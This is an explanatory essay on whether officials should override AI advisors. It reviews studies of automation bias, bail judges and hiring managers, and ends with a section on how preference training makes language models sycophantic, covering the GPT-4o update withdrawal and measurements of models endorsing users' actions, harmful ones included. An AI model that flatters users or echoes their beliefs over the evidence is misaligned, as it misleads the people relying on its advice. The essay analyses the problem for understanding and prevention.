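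Content can also matter through *selective adherence*, which means following advice only when it fits one's existing beliefs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of the teachers' performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

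The second experiment varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that faces negative stereotypes. This effect was about the same whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert, so it depended on whether the advice fit the stereotype rather than on who gave it.

The third experiment repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when pursuing families over childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, and encouraging if true, because it would mean that officials can learn to resist selective adherence. But the third experiment changed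 both the kind of participant and the timing, so it can't show whether civil servants would have behaved the same way without the scandal.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, studied a similar question with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each case they had to choose between two places to wait for the fleeing offender, and a mock AI system recommended one. The officers trusted the system more, and followed it, when it agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendation did not affect their trust.

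The researchers call this confirmation bias, but the result doesn't quite prove it. As in the ministry's calculation, agreement is some evidence that an advisor is reliable, so an officer with good judgement should trust a system more when it agrees. To show bias, the researchers would need to know how often the officers' intuitions were right. They also had no human advisor for comparison, so the officers might have treated a colleague the same way.

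People sometimes accept one answer from a machine but not the opposite answer for reasons unrelated to their wishes. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports two experiments, a field study and interviews with people who assess investments. AI advice against investing influenced these experts, but AI advice to invest had no significant effect. They thought a machine could spot a bad investment from explicit criteria alone, but that recognising a good one also took tacit knowledge, which experienced people have but can't easily write down. When the AI recommended investing, they looked harder at the things they thought it couldn't judge and often came to a different view. Human advice did not produce this pattern.

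By that reasoning, the ministry's planners might accept a forecast of failure more readily than a forecast of success, because poor passenger numbers alone are reason enough not to build a line. But an investor who turns down a proposal usually loses only an opportunity, while the ministry has already announced its route. The planners don't want to be told not to build, so their doubts about the machine and their hopes for the line could have opposite effects on which forecast they accept.

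These experiments better support the idea that people resist unwelcome advice than the idea that they resist machines. The rental students and the participants who judged teachers both responded to what the advice said, and neither group took bad news worse when a machine delivered it. The investors are the exception, and they objected to one kind of machine judgement.

### When disagreement moves people most

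A large experiment from July 2026 seems at first to contradict all this. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI arrives at its answers.) For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. A more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus. After dropping a few rounds that ran out of time, the researchers had 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

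The AI was correct about 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases, and their revised answers in 66%. If they had copied the AI, 91% of participants would have been more accurate than they were in their revised answers.

Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they were almost sure of. Those who put the chance that a person was over 21 at 10% or less, and then heard "over 21", raised their estimate by 29 percentage points on average. Those who put it at 90% or more and heard "under 21" lowered theirs by 20 points. Participants who leaned only slightly against the AI's answer moved about 8 points towards it. When the AI agreed with a participant who was nearly certain, the average change was under one point.

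The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule for comparison with these movements. It uses the AI's actual rates of saying "over 21", which were 83% for people who were over 21 and 30% for those who were not. It also assumes that the starting belief was justified and that the AI's errors were unrelated to the participant's own. The middle two rows use the midpoints of the ranges that the researchers report.

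| Belief before the advice that the person is over 21 | AI's answer | Average belief afterwards | Belief under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

On these assumptions, participants who were almost certain reacted far too strongly to the advice. Those who were unsure reacted far too weakly, discounting the advice as one would expect from earlier research, when it could have helped them most.

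The strong reactions may have been more sensible than the table suggests, because the starting beliefs were probably not justified. Participants were right only 62% of the time, yet one answer in seven put the chance of being over 21 at 96% or more. Suppose that when participants said 2.5%, the person was over 21 in 30% of cases. Someone who knew this about themselves should start from 30%, and Bayes' rule would then take them to 54% after the AI's answer, so a move to 32% would be too small. Elga advises judging oneself by one's record in this way, and perhaps the AI's disagreement reminded people that they had been guessing.

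Even after moving 29 points, the average participant still thought the AI was wrong. A nightclub bouncer who went from 2.5% to 32% would have turned the customer away both before and after the advice. Someone who looked only at those decisions would think the bouncer was stubborn and miss the large change in belief. Similarly, officials at a ministry that overrides its advisor may have become much more worried about the line without becoming worried enough to stop it.

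Participants also seem to have treated agreement as uninformative. On average, those who already put the chance above about 62% did not change their estimates after hearing "over 21", although Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 62% to 82%. Vivalt and Coville found the opposite among policymakers, who revised their estimates of a programme more after good news than after bad.

### Why were these people so willing to change their minds?

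The most likely reason is that participants didn't care how old anybody was. They had a small financial incentive to be accurate and no reason to prefer one answer. Advice such as "over 21" could be unwelcome only because it contradicted what they thought, not because it disappointed them.

The experiment with Danish politicians supports this explanation, since the politicians misread labelled figures far more often when the answer clashed with their politics. An unnamed face is more like the version with schools labelled "A" and "B". But Kovach and colleagues did not vary how much people cared about the answer, so their experiment can't confirm that this made the difference.

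Participants had also just formed their beliefs, in about four seconds, and nobody else had heard them, so the beliefs were easy to drop. The transport minister announced the route two years ago, and changing course would mean explaining to contractors, colleagues and voters why the earlier confidence was misplaced. An official could privately change their mind as much as the participants did and still have good reason not to admit it.

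The researchers gave half the participants the AI's overall accuracy and its rate of correct answers for each age group, and gave the other half no information. The two halves changed their beliefs in much the same way. By the end, they also had similar impressions of the AI's overall accuracy, at 68% and 67%, so the informed half may have learned little that they couldn't work out for themselves. Ministry officials see a few forecasts a year and wait a decade for the outcomes, so they have much less chance to work out an advisor's accuracy, and telling them might do more to persuade them.

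### Pensions and personal dilemmas

In *Do People Follow AI Advice*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. All the employees belonged to workplace pension schemes in which they choose their own investments. After making a first choice, each saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their allocation.

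The gap between the two groups' final choices was 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. It would have been 100% if everyone had copied the advice and 0% if everyone had ignored it. Most participants (81%) changed something, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, but only about halfway. A short written rationale made no detectable difference.

Some participants wrongly believed that their original portfolio was better than the AI's. They made changes as large as everyone else's, but fewer of those changes went in the direction of the advice. The researchers asked about this belief only afterwards, so people may have adopted it to justify what they had done. Either way, a ministry could likewise respond to the forecast with a new timetable, a new oversight board and a revised budget, and show auditors a long list of changes without addressing the shortage of passengers.

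The pension experiment didn't compare AI advice with human advice. It also had no single correct answer, because how much risk to take depends on what a person wants, so stopping halfway was not necessarily a mistake. The paper dates from August 2026, but the researchers ran the experiment in spring 2024 with recommendations from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than today's models.

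People may even seek out an advisor that disagrees with them, as long as it seems to share their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a parent has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who puts family first, one advisor recommended family time because being present matters. Another recommended family time because turning down this promotion would leave the parent free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help care for the children.

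When asked which advisor they would consult, participants most often chose the one that reasoned from their values but reached the opposite decision, in 40% of cases. About 31% of choices went to the advisor that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured, and about 29% to the one that matched only the decision.

This suggests a way to make an unwelcome recommendation easier to hear. If the minister wants the railway to help a poor region, an advisor could point out that spending the money on bus services and a hospital would help the region more. The minister might listen to this more willingly than to a table of losses. An advisor can appeal to the minister's values when making a recommendation, but the finding that the line will not cover its costs has to be judged on the evidence alone.

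The result is weaker evidence of open-mindedness than it appears. The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each person's values favoured, but a parent who puts family first may still have wanted the promotion. Choosing an advisor is also easier than following its advice. When participants imagined using the advisors for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the advisor that matched both their values and the decision. They also became warier as the advisor's role grew, rejecting all three in 12% of choices about which to consult and 38% of choices about which to let act for them.

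### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here combined senior officials, high stakes and a current AI model. The police officers and Dutch civil servants were real officials, but their cases were invented. The pension savers faced something closer to a decision of their own, but their balance was hypothetical and the models are now old. Most of the other participants were students or people recruited online, who could lose a few dollars at most. It would be risky to assume that a minister behaves like any of them, partly because the professional forecasters used an algorithm less than lay people did.

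A government could test this itself by having a human team and an AI model separately forecast each of its large projects. It would keep only the forecasts on which they agree, so that either name could truthfully go on the report, and choose the name at random. Half the reports would go to the officials responsible for the project, and half to officials of similar rank in another department who have no stake in it. If officials reject forecasts attributed to the AI regardless of whose project it is, they distrust the machine, but if they mainly reject unfavourable forecasts about their own projects, regardless of the name on the report, they dislike the answer.

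If each of the 189 projects in the UK's portfolio received an unfavourable report, the government would probably detect a 30-point difference in acceptance between the two kinds of official, but would probably miss a 10-point difference between the human team and the model. Many of the forecasts would be favourable, so a real trial would have to run for several years or include smaller projects.

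## Are overrides usually mistakes?

Overriding an advisor improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the main field studies of hiring managers and bail judges, overruling a statistical tool tended to make the results worse. But a minority of the judges did better than the tool, and doctors were often right to dismiss automated warnings.

### An audit with invented numbers

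Suppose a government reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions on which an AI advisor made a recommendation, and knows the right answer to each. Officials overrode the advisor 100 times, and were right in 40 of those cases and wrong in 60. Because each decision had only two possible answers, the advisor was right whenever an override was wrong. Officials would therefore have made 20 more correct decisions if they had always followed the advisor.

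A ban on overrides would recover those 20 decisions. But one office was right in 8 of its 10 overrides, while the others were right in 32 of 90. The government could do better than a ban by letting only the successful office override.

| Rule | Correct decisions among the 100 disputed ones |
|---|---|
| Every office may override | 8 + 32 = 40 |
| No office may override | 2 + 58 = 60 |
| Only the successful office may override | 8 + 58 = 66 |

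The successful office may have been lucky. If its overrides were really right 40% of the time, it would have about a 1% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. But if ten equally good offices each made ten overrides, the chance that at least one of them did this well would be about 12%. The government should therefore check whether the office still does better than the others on new decisions.

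Even officials whose overrides do harm on balance may know something useful. Suppose the advisor was right in 810 of the 900 decisions where officials followed it and in 60 of the 100 where they overrode it. Officials then overrode it in 40 of the 130 cases where it was wrong (31%) and in 60 of the 870 where it was right (7%). They were far better than chance at spotting its mistakes, but it made so few that most of their overrides were still wrong. The advisor was wrong 40% of the time when officials disagreed with it, compared with 10% when they agreed, so their disagreement was a useful warning. The government would lose that warning if it stopped officials from objecting as well as from overriding.

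The ranking of the offices can also change when the costs of mistakes are counted. In the earlier example, building a failing rail line wastes $4 billion and cancelling a sound one forgoes $1 billion. If all ten of the successful office's overrides were decisions to build, its eight correct ones gained $8 billion and its two mistakes lost $8 billion, so it broke even. If the other offices' 90 overrides were all cancellations, the 32 correct ones saved $128 billion and the 58 mistakes lost $58 billion. Those offices gained $70 billion overall, even though most of their overrides were wrong.

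### Hiring managers who overruled a test

In practice, auditors can rarely fill in all these numbers, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other option. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail against a tool's advice, the defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the judge was right. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. An employer has the same problem with the applicants it turns away.

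Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms filling the same type of low-skilled service job. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against its advice. The firms badly wanted people who would stay, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test increased the average time workers stayed by about 25%, so its ratings contained useful information.

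The researchers couldn't see how rejected applicants would have done, so they compared managers with one another. If managers overrule a test only when they know better, those who overrule more often should end up with better workers. Instead, managers whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed for 6–7% less time. This was true even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

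Some applicants whom managers had passed over were hired in a later month, so a few of the missing outcomes are known. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red hires. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the yellow hires, a difference that could be chance. In the six firms with data on output, exceptions were not associated with higher output, so managers do not appear to have been giving up longer stays to get more productive workers.

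The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to have happened. Their evidence shows that frequent overruling went with worse hires, but it does not show what share of the overrides were mistakes.

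### Why a tenth of bail judges beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, went further towards solving the problem of unseen outcomes. They examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

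A judge might override the tool because she thinks its risk score for a defendant is wrong, or because she wants to release more people in general. Only the first is a disagreement about prediction. To isolate it, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was more lenient than the tool but agreed with its ranking would do as well as the tool in this comparison.

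Some of that 80% had stayed in jail, so their outcomes were missing. The researchers estimated those outcomes using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Those judges' cases show roughly how the whole group would behave if released. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

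On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. Their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though the true share could be below half. The 90% is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that 90% of overrides were mistakes.

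The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, gender, race and political party did not predict which judges would do well. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement, and former police officers were less likely to do well.

The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well.

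The weaker judges also overreacted to news. When police arrested someone for a serious violent crime while that person was on pretrial release, these judges released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them next. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

The differences between judges persisted. When a judge's early cases suggested a misconduct rate one point above the tool's, the judge's later cases averaged 0.69 points above it. The successful office in the invented audit would need to show the same persistence. This result suggests that past overrides can help identify who should be allowed to make more.

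However, these judges had little opportunity to learn anything beyond the information the tool used. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. People who can investigate a case properly might do better.

### A trial where the judge did better than the tool

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion more favourable to human judgement. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose which of 1,891 cases would include a tool's recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without a deposit.

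Randomly selecting which cases come with a recommendation is another way to deal with the unseen outcomes. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without a deposit. If fewer people in one group are released without a deposit and then offend, the judge must have required a deposit from more of the would-be offenders in that group. The researchers can therefore compare the judge's errors with and without the tool, even though they never learn what each person would have done.

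Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the tool automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, both for missed court dates and for new violent crimes. Replacing the judge with a language model of the time also gave worse results. These were interim data from one county.

The two bail studies may not conflict. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, whereas the judge required it in about 25%. Most defendants would not have offended, so the tool, which was harsher, made more errors when every error counted equally. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in harshness by holding the release rate fixed. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still set its threshold in the wrong place. In that case, the judge should change the threshold but keep the ranking.

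In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Managers in Peru and doctors' drug alerts

Human discretion did better in Peru's environmental enforcement agency. In 2023 the agency randomly chose which of its legal analysts would be assigned backlogged cases by managers and which by an algorithm. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) followed 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Analysts finished 44% of their cases on time when managers assigned them and 38% when the algorithm did. After adjusting for differences between the analysts and cases, the gap was about 5 percentage points. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the algorithm made no difference,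 so the evidence is only suggestive.

The managers seem to have known which analysts could handle which cases. They tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, while the algorithm mainly evened out workloads, and most of the lost productivity was in complex cases. But the experiment did not test overrides directly, because the managers never saw the algorithm's list and then overruled it. The agency also had records of analysts' experience, so an algorithm that used them might have closed the productivity gap.

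Doctors override software far more often than judges do. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors overrode 46% to 96% of the warnings, depending on the study. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, considered 63% to 100% of the overrides appropriate for allergy warnings and 0% to 95% for warnings about interactions between drugs.

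*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode interaction warnings most often in a group of primary care practices. Even among these clinicians, reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covered drugs that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function, reviewers judged only 29% of 289 overrides appropriate. "Appropriate" means that the reviewers accepted the doctor's reason, which was often a promise to monitor the patient. Only five of the 23 studies examined whether patients came to harm.

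When most overrides are justified, the reason may be poor software rather than skilled doctors. If 90 out of 100 warnings are false alarms, a doctor who dismisses all 100 without reading them will be right 90% of the time and miss all ten real dangers. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook the warnings that matter. Software with this record would not count as a trusted advisor, so doctors' success in overriding it is weak evidence that a minister would be right to override one.

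### Following advice that is wrong

An audit that covers only overrides leaves out the cases where people followed advice they should have overridden. In the hypothetical example, there were 90 such cases, more than the 60 mistaken overrides.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on this type of error. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate, so these figures don't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

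The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI's only 67 times. They abandoned a correct answer in 38 of these cases and corrected a wrong one in 29, so the advice produced nine extra errors overall.

Expertise and motivation probably explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the nine used people recruited online, who had no stake in the answer and good reason to finish quickly.

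The same person can follow advice too readily and still override it at the wrong times. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Telling such people to override less would not help them notice which recommendations need correcting.

### Do people and AI do better together?

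Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations. The original covered 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better than the people, involving them often made the results worse.

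*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that these losses occurred in decision-making, while combinations did well at creating content. It adds that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall loss, which might have meant the problem was disappearing.

The new analysis suggests that it wasn't. It covers 420 papers, all on generative AI, and uses AI agents to search for studies and extract data so that it can keep up with new research. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 on a scale close to Cohen's *d*, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. If results follow a bell curve, a combination would outperform a person alone about 65% of the time but lose to the better of the two about 60% of the time. The 0.35 estimate is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

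Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

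"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because an institution has to know in advance which one is better. But if the ministry has good evidence that its advisor forecasts better than its planners, it should expect their joint forecasts to be better than the planners' and worse than the advisor's. In an exploratory analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Planners might add more by collecting passenger counts for the advisor than by adjusting its forecasts.

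### Would overrides of a general AI advisor turn out better?

The bail tools and the hiring test answered one question from a fixed set of inputs. The Wisconsin tool used only age and nine facts about criminal history, so a judge could easily have relevant information that the tool did not use. A general AI advisor can read the planners' entire file, so the planners have fewer facts that it lacks. They may still know things that nobody has written down, such as that the contractor's best engineers have just resigned. But on the whole, overrides of a general advisor should be less successful than overrides of these narrower tools.

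But a general advisor's accuracy is often less certain, which could make overrides more successful. Developers fitted the narrow tools to the outcomes of many similar cases, whereas few general AI systems have a long record on railways. Suppose the officials in the invented audit used an advisor that was right only 60% of the time, and still overrode 31% of its mistakes and 7% of its correct answers. About 75% of their overrides would be right, compared with 40% before, even though the officials were no better at spotting mistakes. Whether overrides are usually mistakes therefore depends on the advisor as much as on the people overruling it.

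General advisors can also argue for their answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent, confident language plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but it found no study that tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a language model even when it was wrong.

The results apply less well to one-off strategic decisions. The bail study had thousands of cases, judges assigned almost at random and a single legal objective. A ministry approves a few large projects a year and chooses them itself. It also has several aims, so it can override a recommendation without disputing the forecast behind it.

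Even if every outcome were clear, the ministry would need about 200 overrides to tell reliably whether it was right 60% of the time or only 50%. At three a year, that would take more than sixty years. Its flagship projects are therefore too few to show whether its officials resemble the best tenth of the bail judges or the rest. Forecasts of monthly passenger numbers and completion dates can be checked often enough to give some indication. Without a good record on questions like these, the ministry has little reason to assume that its officials are among the exceptions.

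## How does a model learn to tell its users what they want to hear?

So far, the transport ministry's advisor has made mistakes unrelated to what officials hoped to hear. A language model's mistakes may be related, because part of its training rewards answers that people like. If the advisor's answers are biased towards its users' opinions, the ministry will receive fewer unwelcome forecasts and will rarely need to override one. Officials could easily take this as a sign that their plans are good.

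### How preference training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further on examples of good answers. The model could still answer most questions in many ways. *Preference training* makes it more likely to give the answers that people rate more highly.

The process starts with people choosing between pairs of answers. Suppose a user writes that a new railway is sure to pay for itself and asks what the model thinks. The model produces two answers, one agreeing and one disagreeing, and a person chooses the one they think is better. Developers collect large numbers of these choices.

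People can't rate every answer the model will give during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people would choose. It gives each answer a number, called its reward. In the most common version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on d, the reward of A minus the reward of B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

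The language model then answers many more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the language model could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. The *penalty weight* sets how much the penalty counts against the reward.

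### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Suppose raters see two equally accurate answers and choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. By the formula, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the best possible result of this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by e raised to the power of its reward divided by the penalty weight, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer over the other by about 58. A model that began at even odds would then give the agreeable answer about 98% of the time.

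| Penalty weight | Agreeable answers for each disagreeable one | Share of answers that are agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model agrees exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement, but with smaller weights it agrees almost every time, even though their preference was slight.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, that every agreeable answer scores 0.41 more than every disagreeable one, and that training reaches the theoretical optimum. Real training only approximates this, and developers combine several kinds of reward, so 98% is not a forecast for any actual product.

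The result also depends on the model starting with even odds of giving the agreeable answer. A model that initially gave that answer 1% of the time would end up giving it 37% of the time, while one that started at 0.01% would stay below 1%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training hardly changes the answers of a model that is confident whatever the user believes. The problem would therefore probably be smaller for questions about the capital of France than for questions about a railway's future profits.

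Raters also reward accuracy when they can recognise it. Suppose that when two answers are equally agreeable, raters choose the accurate one 70% of the time, and that the rewards for accuracy and agreement add up. The reward for accuracy is then 0.85, about twice the reward for agreement. If the model must choose between an accurate, unwelcome answer and an inaccurate, agreeable one, the same training leads it to give the accurate answer about 99% of the time.

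But nobody can look up whether a railway will cover its costs in 2040. If raters can pick out the better forecast only 55% of the time, accuracy is worth only 0.20, and the model ends up giving the inaccurate, agreeable forecast about 89% of the time. The same method can therefore make a model more accurate on questions that raters can check and less accurate on the forecasts a ministry most needs.

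### Do raters really prefer agreement?

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. They called sycophancy a general behaviour of AI assistants, "likely driven in part by human preference judgments" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Shapira and colleagues looked for the same preference in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

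They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the raters rewarded. The experiment used questions with known answers, so the share of questions where the scores favour agreement could be quite different for forecasts.

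Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter much, the bias will be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They have not tested this, but it is plausible, because a planner who believes in the rail line is a poor judge of two answers about whether it will fail.

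The researchers also derive a correction that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. In the worked example, subtracting 0.41 would bring the model back to even odds. But the developer has to know that the belief is false, which is easy in a history quiz and impossible when the belief is about a railway that doesn't exist yet. Subtracting the same amount from every answer that agrees with the user would also penalise the model for agreeing when the user is right.

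For forecasts, a developer could replace raters' judgments with a reward based on what later happens, for instance the Brier score. This would remove the raters' bias, but the results take time to arrive, and most of what an advisor writes for a ministry can't be scored this way.

### Why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

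The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the person who asked a question also rated the answer. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also saw cases in which the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

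OpenAI called its longer account an early assessment, and the account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs-up data are therefore a likely but unproven cause.

OpenAI's automated test results looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and released the update, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

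The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check it. A model that had learned to please users too much would have passed easily. The measurement was favourable, and the testers had only a vague impression that something was wrong, much as Boisjoly had only soot and a sketch. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

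### How often do models take the user's side?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did.

The 49% figure appears to mean percentage points. In response to 3,027 requests for everyday advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a difference of 48 points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided against the poster, so the human rate was 0%, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Stanford University (2026) confirms that the 49% covers these two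 sets of prompts. A third set described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of those.

The Reddit figure is hard to interpret by itself. A model that answered at random would have sided with about half the posters, so 51% could reflect poor judgement as much as flattery. The advice requests are better evidence, because the models could have been either more or less supportive than people were.

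Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. The people it sided with were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

Across the experiments, people also rated sycophantic answers about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model roughly 6–9% more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. None of them had seen a record of its accuracy, so they trusted it only in the everyday sense. A developer that judged its models by such ratings would still have a reason to prefer the sycophantic one.

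However, the experiments compared a model that endorsed the user's behaviour with one that disapproved of it and had no neutral condition, so people may have disliked the disapproval more than they enjoyed the endorsement.

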